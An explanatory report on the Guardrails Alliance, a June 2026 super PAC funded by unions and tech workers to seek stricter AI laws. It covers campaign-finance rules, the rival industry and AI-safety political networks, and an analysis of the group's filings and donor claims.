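# The Guardrails Alliance: the super PAC that tech workers and unions launched in June 2026 to seek stricter AI laws

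## What was launched on 18 June 2026, and the rules for super PACs

The Guardrails Alliance is an American political group that campaigns for stricter laws on artificial intelligence. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Two Democratic organizers, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, launched it on 18 June 2026, four and a half months before the midterm elections to Congress, with money from tech employees, labor unions and parents. The New York Times reported that the group had about $5 million at its disposal and hoped to raise $15 million over the election cycle, figures that The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026) repeated the next day. Wimbish (2026), in *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC*,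 wrote instead that the group had "already raised" $5 million. The two descriptions differ slightly because money at a group's disposal can include pledges, and the filings that could settle the matter came later.

The organizers named Leading the Future as their opponent from the start. That super PAC network backs candidates who favor light rules for AI and has more than $100 million, much of it from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Thomas told the Times, "This is not about matching them dollar for dollar." Thomas wanted the Guardrails Alliance to be a "political home" for people who fear that the industry is trying to buy elections. A spokesperson told Wimbish that the group would follow Leading the Future from race to race "to expose their money and agenda".

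Thomas is the executive director, according to the Common Dreams author page *Shaunna Thomas*. She co-founded the gender justice organization UltraViolet and used to run it. Hunt-Hendrix co-founded Solidaire and Way to Win, two networks of progressive donors. A third organizer, Adam Green, is a founding board member of Guardrails Action, a nonprofit that opened alongside the super PAC to lobby against the AI industry. He earlier co-founded the Progressive Change Campaign Committee, which works to elect progressive Democrats. All three made their names in left-wing organizing, not in technology or AI safety research, and the language of the launch reflected that. In a remark to the Times that Blavity reprinted, Thomas spoke of a chance to "stop this autocratic takeover of the Trump administration and the tech sector".

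*Who we are*, a web page in Guardrails Alliance's name, sets out broader aims in a milder tone. The group promises to make public the donor networks behind deregulation, to support candidates "at every level" who will pass AI safety rules, and to build a coalition of workers, parents and advocates. The page also states, "We are not anti-technology." In *The AI Factions*, a field guide to AI politics from the Higher Ground Institute, Gage (2026) classes the group as "AI Populists", people who think the problem is who controls AI and not the technology itself. Gage distinguishes them from the AI safety camp, which mainly fears that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

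The plan depended on voters already disliking the industry. There was some evidence that they did, though people who dislike a technology don't necessarily vote on that basis. In a Pew Research poll that Wimbish cites, 16 percent of respondents expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and 40 percent expected a negative one. Two thirds thought the government would do nothing meaningful to regulate it.

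### What a super PAC may and may not do

A group becomes a political committee once it takes in or spends more than $1,000 in a calendar year. It then has ten days to register with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), to which super PACs report their donors and spending. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, a committee gives its name and address and identifies its treasurer, the keeper of its financial records, its bank and any affiliated committees. It also ticks a box for "independent expenditure-only". A group may register before it raises or spends any money. The Guardrails Alliance registered in May 2026, the month before its public launch.

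After that it can accept donations of any size from individuals, corporations, labor unions and other political committees. Individual donors must be US citizens or green card holders, as Political Law Briefing (2026) explains in a guide for lawyers. This limits who can give to a group that courts tech workers, because engineers on temporary work visas may not donate.

The rules restrict how a super PAC spends its money. It exists to make independent expenditures, which must meet two conditions set out by the FEC (2010). The message must "expressly advocate" the election or defeat of a clearly identified federal candidate, and the spender must not act in concert with, or at the request or suggestion of, the candidate, the candidate's committee, a political party or the agents of any of them. A super PAC also may not contribute money to a candidate or a party, or to another PAC that contributes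 to them. Free goods and services count as contributions, and so do ads that the super PAC plans with a candidate or party.

The group made its first purchase on launch day, spending $250,000 on two videos supporting Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Super PAC rules allowed it to write the ads, choose the channels and spend as much as it wanted, but not to give money to the campaign or ask the campaign what the ads should say.

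### Where unlimited giving comes from

Super PACs were not possible before 2010, because federal law barred corporations and unions from using their general funds to campaign for or against candidates and capped individual contributions to a political committee at $5,000 a year. Two court rulings in 2010, nine weeks apart, removed both limits.

The first case concerned a documentary about Hillary Clinton made by Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation. The group wanted to offer it on cable television just before the 2008 presidential primaries, but the law then forbade corporations to pay for campaign ads. On 21 January 2010 the Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that the government could not ban independent spending by corporations. USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* notes that the ruling freed unions too. This matters here because teachers' unions are among the Guardrails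 Alliance's backers. According to the FEC's summary, the Court left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and the duty to report independent spending and label the ads.

The second case, SpeechNow.org v. FEC, was about limits on contributions. SpeechNow was an association of individuals who wanted to pool their money for election ads, and some of them wanted to give more than the $5,000 cap. In November 2007 it asked the FEC whether the cap applied. The FEC's lawyers drafted an opinion that it did, but the agency had only two of the four commissioners it needed to answer. SpeechNow sued in February 2008.

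It lost before the trial judge, whose reasons still hold up fairly well. The judge reasoned that a donor to such a group speaks only by proxy, through the group, so a cap on gifts burdens speech less than a cap on spending would. The judge also cited the 2004 election, when outside groups with close ties to the parties had spent millions, and concluded that "nominally independent" organizations were well placed to sell access to politicians and that wealthy donors could hide behind groups with "dubious and misleading names".

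On 26 March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected this. The government may cap political gifts only to prevent corruption, and the Supreme Court had just held that independent spending gives it no such reason to step in. The appeals judges therefore held that gifts to a group that only spends independently "cannot corrupt or create the appearance of corruption", as the FEC quotes them. The ruling ended the caps on gifts to these committees, which soon became known as super PACs, the name also used in Campaign Legal Center's *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*.

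The rules for super PACs depend on that premise, so a reader who suspects that a politician would feel grateful for a $5 million ad campaign will doubt the rules too. The Guardrails Alliance complains that a few AI investors can buy elections, which the two rulings allow, but it relies on the same rulings to take unlimited money from unions.

SpeechNow did lose one argument, that registering and reporting were too burdensome. The judges held that voters have an interest in knowing who is behind an election ad and who paid for it. The Guardrails Alliance depends heavily on that part of the decision, because a campaign that names an opponent's donors needs a public list of them.

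### What voters can see, and when

Committees file two kinds of report on different schedules, and the faster kind covers spending. Until 20 days before an election, FEC rules require a committee that spends $10,000 or more on independent expenditures to report within 48 hours, and again for each further $10,000. In the last 20 days, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours, which the FEC counts from when the ad reaches the public. New York held its primary on 23 June, so the 24-hour rule applied to ads that the Guardrails Alliance began to run on 18 June.

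These public reports show whom a committee paid, how much and on what date, but not who its donors are. Donors appear in the slower, regular reports, which a super PAC files monthly or quarterly in an election year. The regular reports also repeat the spending and give the committee's cash on hand, the money it still holds on the last day covered. One more regular report is due after the general election; Gage notes that the 2026 deadline was 3 December.

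Groups can easily exploit the gap between the two deadlines. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that favors tighter rules, describes groups that route money through other committees shortly before a vote, so that the original donors are revealed only after the election. It cites a new committee, Kentucky 4th PAC, which quickly spent $6.5 million supporting Representative Thomas Massie. Two weeks before the Guardrails launch, two Democrats in Congress proposed a bill against such "pop-up" super PACs, which HuffPost's *Democrats Are Taking Aim At One Of The Most Deceptive Practices* (2026) describes as groups that form weeks or days before an election and spend millions.

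Judged only by its timing, the Guardrails Alliance looked a bit like one of these. It registered in May and bought its first ads five days before a primary, and any gift it received in the two weeks before the launch did not have to appear in a regular report until July. But it named its main organizational backers on the first day and planned to stay active for the whole election year. It described its individual donors only in general terms, as a wide range of people that included current and former tech workers.

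### The nonprofit alongside

Guardrails Action, the super PAC's sister organization, is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. It may lobby and do some political work, and it generally doesn't have to name its donors publicly. Because the tax status is meant for groups that promote "social welfare", electing candidates cannot be its main activity.

Where "some" political work becomes too much is constantly disputed. In March 2026 the watchdog Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) asked the FEC to act against a Wisconsin nonprofit, Americans 4 Security. CREW's *Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the organization was "a political committee in disguise" that used its tax status to influence elections without informing the public. The distinction matters because a political committee must publish its donors. A nonprofit that pays for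 the occasional election ad does not become a committee, but it must still report the spending on a separate form, as the FEC's *24- and 48-Hour Reports of Independent Expenditures periods* explains.

A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, which then lists the nonprofit as the donor without naming the people who funded it. Campaign finance reformers regard this as one of the worst results of Citizens United. Wealthy donors now make "prolific use" of nonprofits to spend on elections while hiding their identities, according to Campaign Legal Center's *Defending Federal Limits on Corporate Spending in Elections (Citizens United v. FEC)*.

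Groups commonly pair a super PAC with a 501(c)(4), including on the AI safety side. Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that wants stronger oversight of AI, is tied to three super PACs, one for each party and one for both, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It does not disclose its donors. Its $20 million gift from the AI company Anthropic is public because Anthropic chose to announce it, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat.

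The Guardrails super PAC buys ads about candidates, while its affiliated nonprofit lobbies and presses candidates for commitments. In October 2026 Guardrails Action wrote to candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). The threat was credible mainly because the super PAC could buy ads against them. The arrangement also means that the nonprofit can keep its donors private, even though the organization is devoted to exposing political donors.

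### Preemption

The main dispute in American AI policy in 2025 and 2026 was over preemption, that is, whether federal law or policy should override state AI laws. The Constitution puts federal law above state law, so Congress can cancel every state AI statute at once, even without replacing them. The states had moved first. In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener wrote Senate Bill 1047, which Fortune (2026) calls the first state-level guidelines for advanced AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it as too broad and a threat to innovation. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the idea, according to Fortune (2025), but senators of both parties opposed it and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Leading the Future started that August. By the end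 of the year California had a narrower safety law, New York had the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents, and President Trump had issued an executive order aimed at blocking state rules. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and the RAISE Act remained law.

The industry argues that fifty sets of rules would slow AI down and give China an advantage, and Leading the Future's directors warned at its launch of a "patchwork of regulation". The states reply that nobody else is doing the job. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York defended the RAISE Act by saying that "the federal government lags behind". *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future says it supports federal regulation, and the article on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu finds that the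 group and Public First both favor some guardrails, including child safety online. But a federal law that overrides the states would leave companies with fewer duties than they have now if it is weak, and could leave them with more if it is strong. That is why it matters who sits in Congress when the law is written, and why both sides began to spend on House primaries.

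## The industry money it opposes, and the other pro-regulation groups

Leading the Future started first and had the most money. It registered with the FEC on 15 August 2025. In its launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), it promised to elect "pro-innovation" candidates from both parties. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, which owns stakes in many AI companies, and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The announcement also listed Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir; Ron Conway, an investor in young start-ups; and Perplexity, an AI search company.

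Two political consultants run the group, one from each party. Zac Moffatt was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign and heads Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. Josh Vlasto worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo.

Most of the money came from a few of the listed backers. By the end of April 2026, a16z and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, had given about $50 million, and the Brockmans had given $25 million. Perplexity gave $100,000. Conway and a company that Lonsdale appears to control gave a combined $750,000 to the group's two affiliates.

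### How the money moves

The lead committee collects the large gifts but had bought no election ads itself by late April, according to a complaint Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed with the FEC. It passes money to two other super PACs that buy the ads, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Their mission statements are almost identical except for the party. Each had received $10 million by the end of March and $20 million by the end of June. The lead committee also sent $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state committee that supported the Republican Byron Donalds for governor.

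A Democratic candidate might not want help from a committee that also elects Republicans, so the split makes the network's help easier to accept. The network hasn't treated the parties equally, though. In July, Citation Needed, the writer Molly White's project tracking tech money in politics, counted $9.3 million spent for Republicans and $7.2 million for Democrats. The network had also spent $8 million against Democrats and nothing against Republicans.

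The fourth part is Build American AI, a 501(c)(4) that runs issue ads. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) describes it as an offshoot of the super PAC, promoting federal AI regulation in place of state regulation. It began with a $10 million campaign for what its director, Nathan Leamer, called "a uniform national approach to AI" (quoted in Gizmodo). By August 2026 it had moved on to defending data centers, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, and was launching a super PAC of its own, Building the Future.

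### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future takes its design from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*, reported at the launch of Leading the Future that Andreessen Horowitz had been one of Fairshake's largest donors and Vlasto its spokesman. Fairshake built up a very large reserve, gave generously to allies and potential allies in both parties, and attacked a few opponents hard. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, which she lost, and helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic.

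Nobody can show that the money decided either race, but the strategy works as long as other politicians believe it did. A member of Congress considering a strict bill then has to weigh the risk of millions of dollars in attack ads, so the reserve has an effect even when unspent. The crypto industry got much of what it wanted. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) puts Fairshake's spending at $200 million and notes that a major bill on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency, later became law.

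Leading the Future followed the same plan. By early July it had backed 28 candidates, of whom 25 had won their primaries and one had lost, according to CNBC. That record is weaker evidence of its power than it looks, because a group that wants friends in Congress has good reason to back candidates who are likely to win anyway. It also spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, as a warning to others.

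Public opinion weakens the comparison with crypto. Most voters probably had no strong view on stablecoins, so a politician could give in to Fairshake with little political risk. By contrast, a Gallup poll found that 70 percent of Americans opposed new AI data centers in their own area. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) quotes Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, who argues that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". A candidate attacked by AI investors can therefore advertise the fact, and the Guardrails Alliance built its campaign on that possibility.

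The White House also complained about the group, saying it helped Democrats. Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit backed by Trump's adviser David Sacks, planned to score lawmakers on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support and oppose. It said it would spend $100 million.

### The argument for one national law

A company can sell the same AI model in all fifty states at once. If the states set different rules for it, the company has to meet all of them or build separate versions. Leading the Future argues that Congress should create a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI", as Vlasto put it to CNBC. Vlasto also called this urgent because people are adopting the technology quickly and at scale.

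The group ties the argument to jobs and China. Moffatt and Vlasto said in April that they would choose candidates by their commitment to a national framework that "creates American jobs" and protects users. In its launch announcement, the group promised to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that without the right policies "we risk ceding the future of AI". The argument is serious and has support in Congress. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that state laws are "hurting innovation" and that overriding them would be the foundation of any Republican bill.

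The argument leaves open how strict the national law would be. Public First Action, the main rival group, has consistently accused Leading the Future of praising a federal standard in public while fighting all regulation in private. Vlasto denies that Leading the Future opposes state laws and points out that it supports the RAISE Act.

That example only partly supports Vlasto's argument. Before Governor Hochul signed the act, lawmakers agreed to her demands to weaken its reporting requirements and cut its penalties, which brought it closer to California's law. Leading the Future supports that version, and it opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one. So the group accepts some rules, as long as they are light and much the same everywhere, and it will spend heavily to stop people who want stricter ones.

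### What the totals count

News reports give very different figures for the size of the network, mostly because the figures are from different dates and don't all count the same things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $100 million | August 2025 | Money promised to the whole operation, by its own account |
| $125 million | End of 2025 | Money raised, by the group's own account |
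| More than $140 million | April 2026 | Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliated groups, by their own account |
| $75.8 million | July 2026 | Receipts of the three federal super PACs, on Citation Needed's tracker |
| $31.5 million | 30 June 2026 | Cash on hand of the lead committee alone |
| About $50 million | August 2026 | Cash held by the nonprofit, Build American AI |

The April figures come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, the June figure from its *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, and the nonprofit's figure from its *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

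The $75.8 million is the most reliable of the fundraising totals because anyone can check it against named gifts. a16z's $50 million, the Brockmans' $25 million and the $850,000 from Perplexity, Lonsdale's company and Conway add up to $75.85 million. Campaign Legal Center's total is higher because its complaint lists $50 million from a16z and another $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz. These are almost certainly the same gifts counted twice, once under the firm's name and once under its owners'. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group critical of the industry, also read the first-quarter filing as showing what appeared to be "a partner donation from a16z".

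The lead committee's cash balance supports this reading. If the committee took in about $75 million and transferred $43 million, it should have had roughly $32 million left in June, and it reported $31.5 million. A web page in Guardrails Alliance's name credits Andreessen with more than $75 million, labeled "a16z + personal", but that figure seems to count $25 million twice.

The network claims $140 million, about $64 million more than the receipts in the filings. Some of the difference is probably money given to Build American AI, which does not report to the FEC as a super PAC does and which held about $50 million in August. Some may have been pledged but not yet paid. The network's claimed total rose by about $15 million between the end of 2025 and April 2026, but the lead committee received $25 million in the first quarter, so the earlier total apparently already included part of that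 money. Donors can also fail to pay what they pledged or get their gifts back. Curi reported that Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation by early October.

The $5 million reported for the Guardrails Alliance is best compared with the $75.8 million, since both figures describe money for super PACs. The larger totals give a better idea of what the industry could spend overall, including on public opinion and legislation.

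### A complaint about hidden payees

The super PACs in the network disclose their donors, but Campaign Legal Center, a nonprofit that wants stricter enforcement of election law, accuses them of hiding whom they pay. It filed its complaint against Think Big and American Mission on 5 May 2026.

Think Big reported paying 96.8 percent of its money, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission paid 94.4 percent of its money to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies were registered in Delaware on the same day, 30 October 2025, and gave mail centers in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website or any known client outside the network. Yet Think Big reported that Lantern provided polling, research, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. Campaign Legal Center concludes that other firms did the work and that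 the two companies only passed on the money.

The question is not clear-cut, because under FEC practice a committee normally has to name the firm it hires but not that firm's subcontractors. The rule goes back to a 1983 FEC opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, which relied on three facts: the vendor was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail all three tests. It cites cases in which the FEC acted against campaigns that had used a vendor to hide who was being paid. In one, the Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted routing payments through a media firm to conceal dealings with a company linked to the white supremacist David Duke.

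But in 2022 three FEC commissioners voted to dismiss a similar complaint against a committee called MAGA PAC, partly on the view that a committee must name the final recipient only when the firm in between merely passes the money along. By that reasoning, this case depends on whether Lantern and Summit Ridge did any of the work themselves. Public records don't show whether either has any employees, but an investigation could find out.

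The two super PACs deny wrongdoing and say they complied with the law, according to *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026). They did not change the arrangement in response. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The group did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

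The motive is unclear. Campaign Legal Center lawyer Saurav Ghosh suggests in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that vendors may have feared public criticism for working against AI rules. Consultants also usually work for only one party, and politicians might punish them for joining an operation that helps both.

### The Public First network

The largest opponent of Leading the Future is the Public First network, which began a few months after it. Two former members of Congress lead the network, Democrat Brad Carson of Oklahoma and Republican Chris Stewart of Utah. Its super PACs are Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC for both parties. The network is structured much like Leading the Future, except that its nonprofit, Public First Action, supplies much of the money for elections.

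Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. When it announced the first gift, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted openness from developers of the most powerful models, controls on chip exports, and rules against AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards than the states had. It argued that such rules would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less".

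Most reporters assumed that the February gift would pay for election ads. About two months later, Anthropic told the newsletter Transformer that it had barred that use. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had mentioned the restriction before, and Anthropic did so only when Transformer asked whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* concluded that the network might be "a paper tiger". The July announcement stated that the restriction applied to both gifts and to elections at every level.

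The restriction matters less than that verdict implies. Anthropic's money for public education frees other donors' money for elections. It may also increase the amount the group can legally spend on politics. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to keep politics below half of its spending, so each dollar spent on education allows nearly a dollar for candidates. By early July the network had spent $20 million on elections, close to Leading the Future's $24 million. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the last ten days, according to Axios.

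It will not say who gave the rest, which is the most justified criticism of the network. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that unnamed donors had sent at least $5.5 million to the super PACs through the nonprofit by the spring. Jobs and Democracy PAC then received nearly $10 million more from the nonprofit in the second quarter. None of that could properly have been Anthropic's money, so voters cannot tell whose it was. Transformer pointed out that Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top policy issue, and that Leading the Future does better on this point because its super PACs don't take their money from a nonprofit.

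Some donors gave directly to the super PACs, so their names are public. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, had given $500,000 by the spring and told Transformer that hiding donors behind a nonprofit "seems pretty standard". The practice is standard, but that is a poor defense for a group that demands openness from others.

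### How the Guardrails Alliance differs

The Guardrails Alliance and Public First share a main opponent, Leading the Future, and both want stronger rules than it does. They disagree about whether an AI company can be an ally. Guardrails campaigns against the power of the AI industry, and Anthropic is one of the industry's most powerful companies. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats the two big networks as parts of one problem. It counts Anthropic among the AI companies, executives and investors that together gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms.

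Critics also say that Anthropic prefers rules it has chosen itself. Lansing (2026) notes in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* that the company opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, later endorsed a much weaker law, and was promoting its own bill in Congress by October 2026. The suspicion is reasonable, though the evidence is mixed. In its filing to sell shares, Anthropic told investors that the measures it advocates could raise its costs and slow its growth, and a company that wanted only to protect itself would find it easier to support Leading the Future.

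The other large difference is party. Public First spends on Republicans, including about $250,000 for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, and in July its nonprofit began a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Carson also accepts that a comprehensive federal law could override state laws, telling CNBC that in that case "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order". Guardrails seems unlikely to run a similar conservative project, given what Thomas said about the Trump administration at the Guardrails launch. But any federal AI law will probably need Republican votes, and Public First is better placed to find them.

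A politician can dismiss Public First as one AI company's friends fighting another's, but that answer works less well against the teachers and engineers behind Guardrails. The Next Web (2026) observed at the launch that the pro-safety side "has deep pockets too" and that Guardrails was new in trying to turn discontent among tech workers into votes. For its first campaign, however, Guardrails chose the same candidate as Public First, Alex Bores.

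## Where the Guardrails Alliance gets its money

The Guardrails Alliance attacks its opponents over their donors, so its own donors matter more than they would for most super PACs. At the launch, the group presented itself as a coalition of tech workers and labor unions. *A tech worker-backed PAC is bringing a $5M knife* (2026) says it also presents itself as a populist movement funded by small donations. There is decent evidence that it is such a coalition but hardly any that it runs on small donations, and the largest individual gift on record is $200,000 from an engineer.

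### Five organizations

Wimbish lists five organizations that fund the super PAC. Two represent educators. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is a national teachers' union, and the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has been affiliated with it since 2022. The other three are progressive political groups. The Working Families Party is a small left-wing party that mostly backs Democrats. Movement Voter Project passes donors' money to local organizing groups. UltraViolet Action is the political arm of UltraViolet, Thomas's former organization.

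Neither Wimbish nor Gage says how much each organization gave. Gage, using FEC data after the election, names the AFT, the AAUP and AI-industry employees as the super PAC's sources of money. This shorter list might mean that the educators gave more than the three political groups, or it might just be shorthand. The super PAC has to list any large gift from these organizations in its regular public reports, which the FEC keeps under committee number C00949487.

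Those reports list only the organization that gave the money directly. When that is a teachers' union, voters can tell roughly whose money it is. But Movement Voter Project collects money from many donors and passes it on, so voters learn much less about who the original donors were.

The list includes no AI companies, and Thomas says the group has no large corporate donors, whereas the Public First network has money from Anthropic. The list doesn't include any organizations of tech workers either. It consists mostly of the kinds of groups that fund progressive campaigns in general, so the claim that tech workers back the Guardrails Alliance has to rest on gifts from individuals.

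### What OpenAI employees gave

The super PAC's July filing lists two gifts from people at OpenAI. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave $200,000, and Gabriel Wu, a safety researcher, gave $5,000. The gifts add up to the $205,000 that Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in August.

Other gifts were known only from the group's own statements at that point. According to the Center for Political Accountability (2026), a nonprofit that tracks corporate political spending, Guardrails told WIRED that two alignment researchers, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, had given $5,000 each, and that at least three more current employees would appear in later filings. HRKatha, a human resources news site, lists all four amounts without separating the confirmed gifts from the others. They total $215,000, and 93 percent of that came from Cerón Uribe.

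Mission Local reports that Cerón Uribe also gave $200,000 to Dream NYC, another super PAC. Gage describes Dream NYC as an ally of the Public First network that draws on staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. The Center for Political Accountability puts the engineer's disclosed giving to two super PACs and three candidates at $428,000 or more. Gage's "AI Populists" and the AI safety camp therefore evidently share at least one large donor.

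Public First seems to have raised much more from tech employees than Guardrails, which advertises their support. Axios reported from second-quarter filings that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had together given more than $2 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC. That total may include the $1 million from Dario Amodei, who is not a rank-and-file worker. Even without his donation, the total is about five times what the two OpenAI employees had given Guardrails. The comparison is a bit unfair, since Guardrails had been open for only a few weeks and may have had donors at other AI companies.

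Reporters also expected the July filing to name John O'Farrell as a donor. He joined Andreessen Horowitz as a partner in 2010 and left in 2026. The firm is Leading the Future's biggest backer, so a gift of any size from him would give Guardrails useful publicity. But "tech worker" is a very loose description of a former venture capital partner.

### Testing the $5 million

The group reportedly had about $5 million on 18 June. On 30 June, its super PAC declared nearly $400,000 in cash on hand, according to Axios.

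A committee's report has to balance in the same way as a bank statement:

opening cash + receipts − spending = closing cash

The super PAC registered in May, so it started with nothing. Mission Local puts its spending in support of Bores at nearly $300,000, and all of that must have gone on ads before the 23 June primary. Rounding both figures up slightly gives:

$0 + receipts − $300,000 = $400,000

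So the super PAC had taken in about $700,000 by the end of June. The true figure is lower if it had not yet paid all its advertising bills. It is higher if the super PAC also paid for staff, lawyers or fundraising, but probably nowhere near $5 million.

Early spending is therefore the least plausible explanation. If the super PAC held $5 million on launch day, it paid out about $4.6 million in twelve days, and the Bores ads account for only $300,000 of that. The other $4.3 million would have to be overheads or transfers to other groups. A transfer that large would have stood out in the filing, but Axios mentioned none by Guardrails when it reported the transfers that Leading the Future and Public First made in the same quarter.

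Pledges fit the numbers much better. A union can promise money on launch day and pay it in stages or after its board approves it, and the super PAC doesn't report the money until it arrives. Organizers may also want to count pledges so that the group looks strong on its first day.

Money held by Guardrails Action, the affiliated 501(c)(4), is at least as good an explanation. The next press report of the group's fundraising total, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), put it at $11.7 million "between its super PAC and 501(c)(4)". If the organizers also combined the two in June, much of the $5 million could have been in the nonprofit, and the super PAC's filing would not include it. Other groups also keep money in their nonprofits. For example, the three Public First super PACs held only about $2.1 million between them on 30 June, although their nonprofit had sent nearly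 $10 million to one of them during the quarter.

In early October, the super PAC announced a $1.2 million advertising campaign, Curi reported. That is three times the cash it had in June, so it must have received, or been counting on, at least $800,000 more. But money that arrived after June can explain a figure published in June only if donors had already promised it, so later receipts are not really a separate explanation from pledges.

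That leaves pledges and the nonprofit. The June filing doesn't distinguish between them, because a super PAC doesn't report gifts to its sister organization or pledges. Given how the group's total was counted in October, the nonprofit seems slightly more likely to account for most of the gap, but this is a guess, and both could easily have contributed.

The launch figure may well have been honest, but it misled readers about the super PAC's size. The usual comparison in June was $5 million against $100 million, or 20 to 1. On 30 June, Leading the Future's lead committee had $31.5 million in cash and the Guardrails Alliance had $400,000, a ratio of nearly 80 to 1. The industry network's three federal super PACs had raised $75.8 million, more than 100 times the Alliance's total receipts.

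### How much came from small donors

The known gifts allow only a rough division of the $700,000.

| Source | Amount by 30 June 2026 | Share of about $700,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe | $200,000 | 29 percent |
| Gabriel Wu | $5,000 | Less than 1 percent |
| Unions, advocacy groups, other large donors and small donors together | About $495,000 | 71 percent |

The shares depend on the estimated total. If the super PAC had raised $900,000 by the end of June and spent the extra $200,000 on staff and lawyers, Cerón Uribe's share would fall to 22 percent, which is still a large part to come from one person.

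Small donors could have supplied the whole 71 percent only if all five organizations and every other large donor had given nothing by then. Wimbish reported in June that the progressive groups had already begun contributing, so the small-donor share is probably well below 71 percent. The exact share depends on how much the unions gave. The figures don't show that amount, so the separate shares for unions and advocacy groups can't be estimated either.

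A donation is usually considered small if it is $200 or less, because a committee has to name a donor only once that person's gifts for the year pass that amount. The four OpenAI gifts were all far larger. Wu, Steele and Wolfe each gave $5,000, and Cerón Uribe gave $200,000. Before the SpeechNow ruling of 2010, the legal limit on yearly gifts to such a committee was $5,000, so all but Cerón Uribe could have given the same amount under the old rules.

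The launch figure is strong evidence against the small-donor description. Raising $5 million in $50 gifts takes 100,000 donors, and the group reported that sum on the day it introduced itself to the public, before most potential small donors could have heard of it. The money given or promised by 18 June almost certainly came from a small number of organizations and wealthy individuals. This is normal for a new political group, and small donors may have joined later, when the ads and news coverage reached them.

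Trackers built on FEC filings are better at finding tech workers than at finding small donors. Transformer's *AI Policy FEC Tracker*, which Gage uses, collects new filings every six hours and sorts individual gifts by the employer each donor lists. It matches common variations of a company's name and traces gifts made through an intermediary to the committee that finally receives them. Its donor data comes from itemized receipts, which list gifts one by one. A $50 gift usually doesn't appear there by name because the committee reports its small gifts as a single total. The tracker can also miss people whom Guardrails would call tech workers, such as a researcher who has left OpenAI and now lists no employer.

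Dividing that total by the super PAC's total receipts would give its small-donor share. The same calculation isn't possible for Guardrails Action, which does not have to publish a comparable breakdown.

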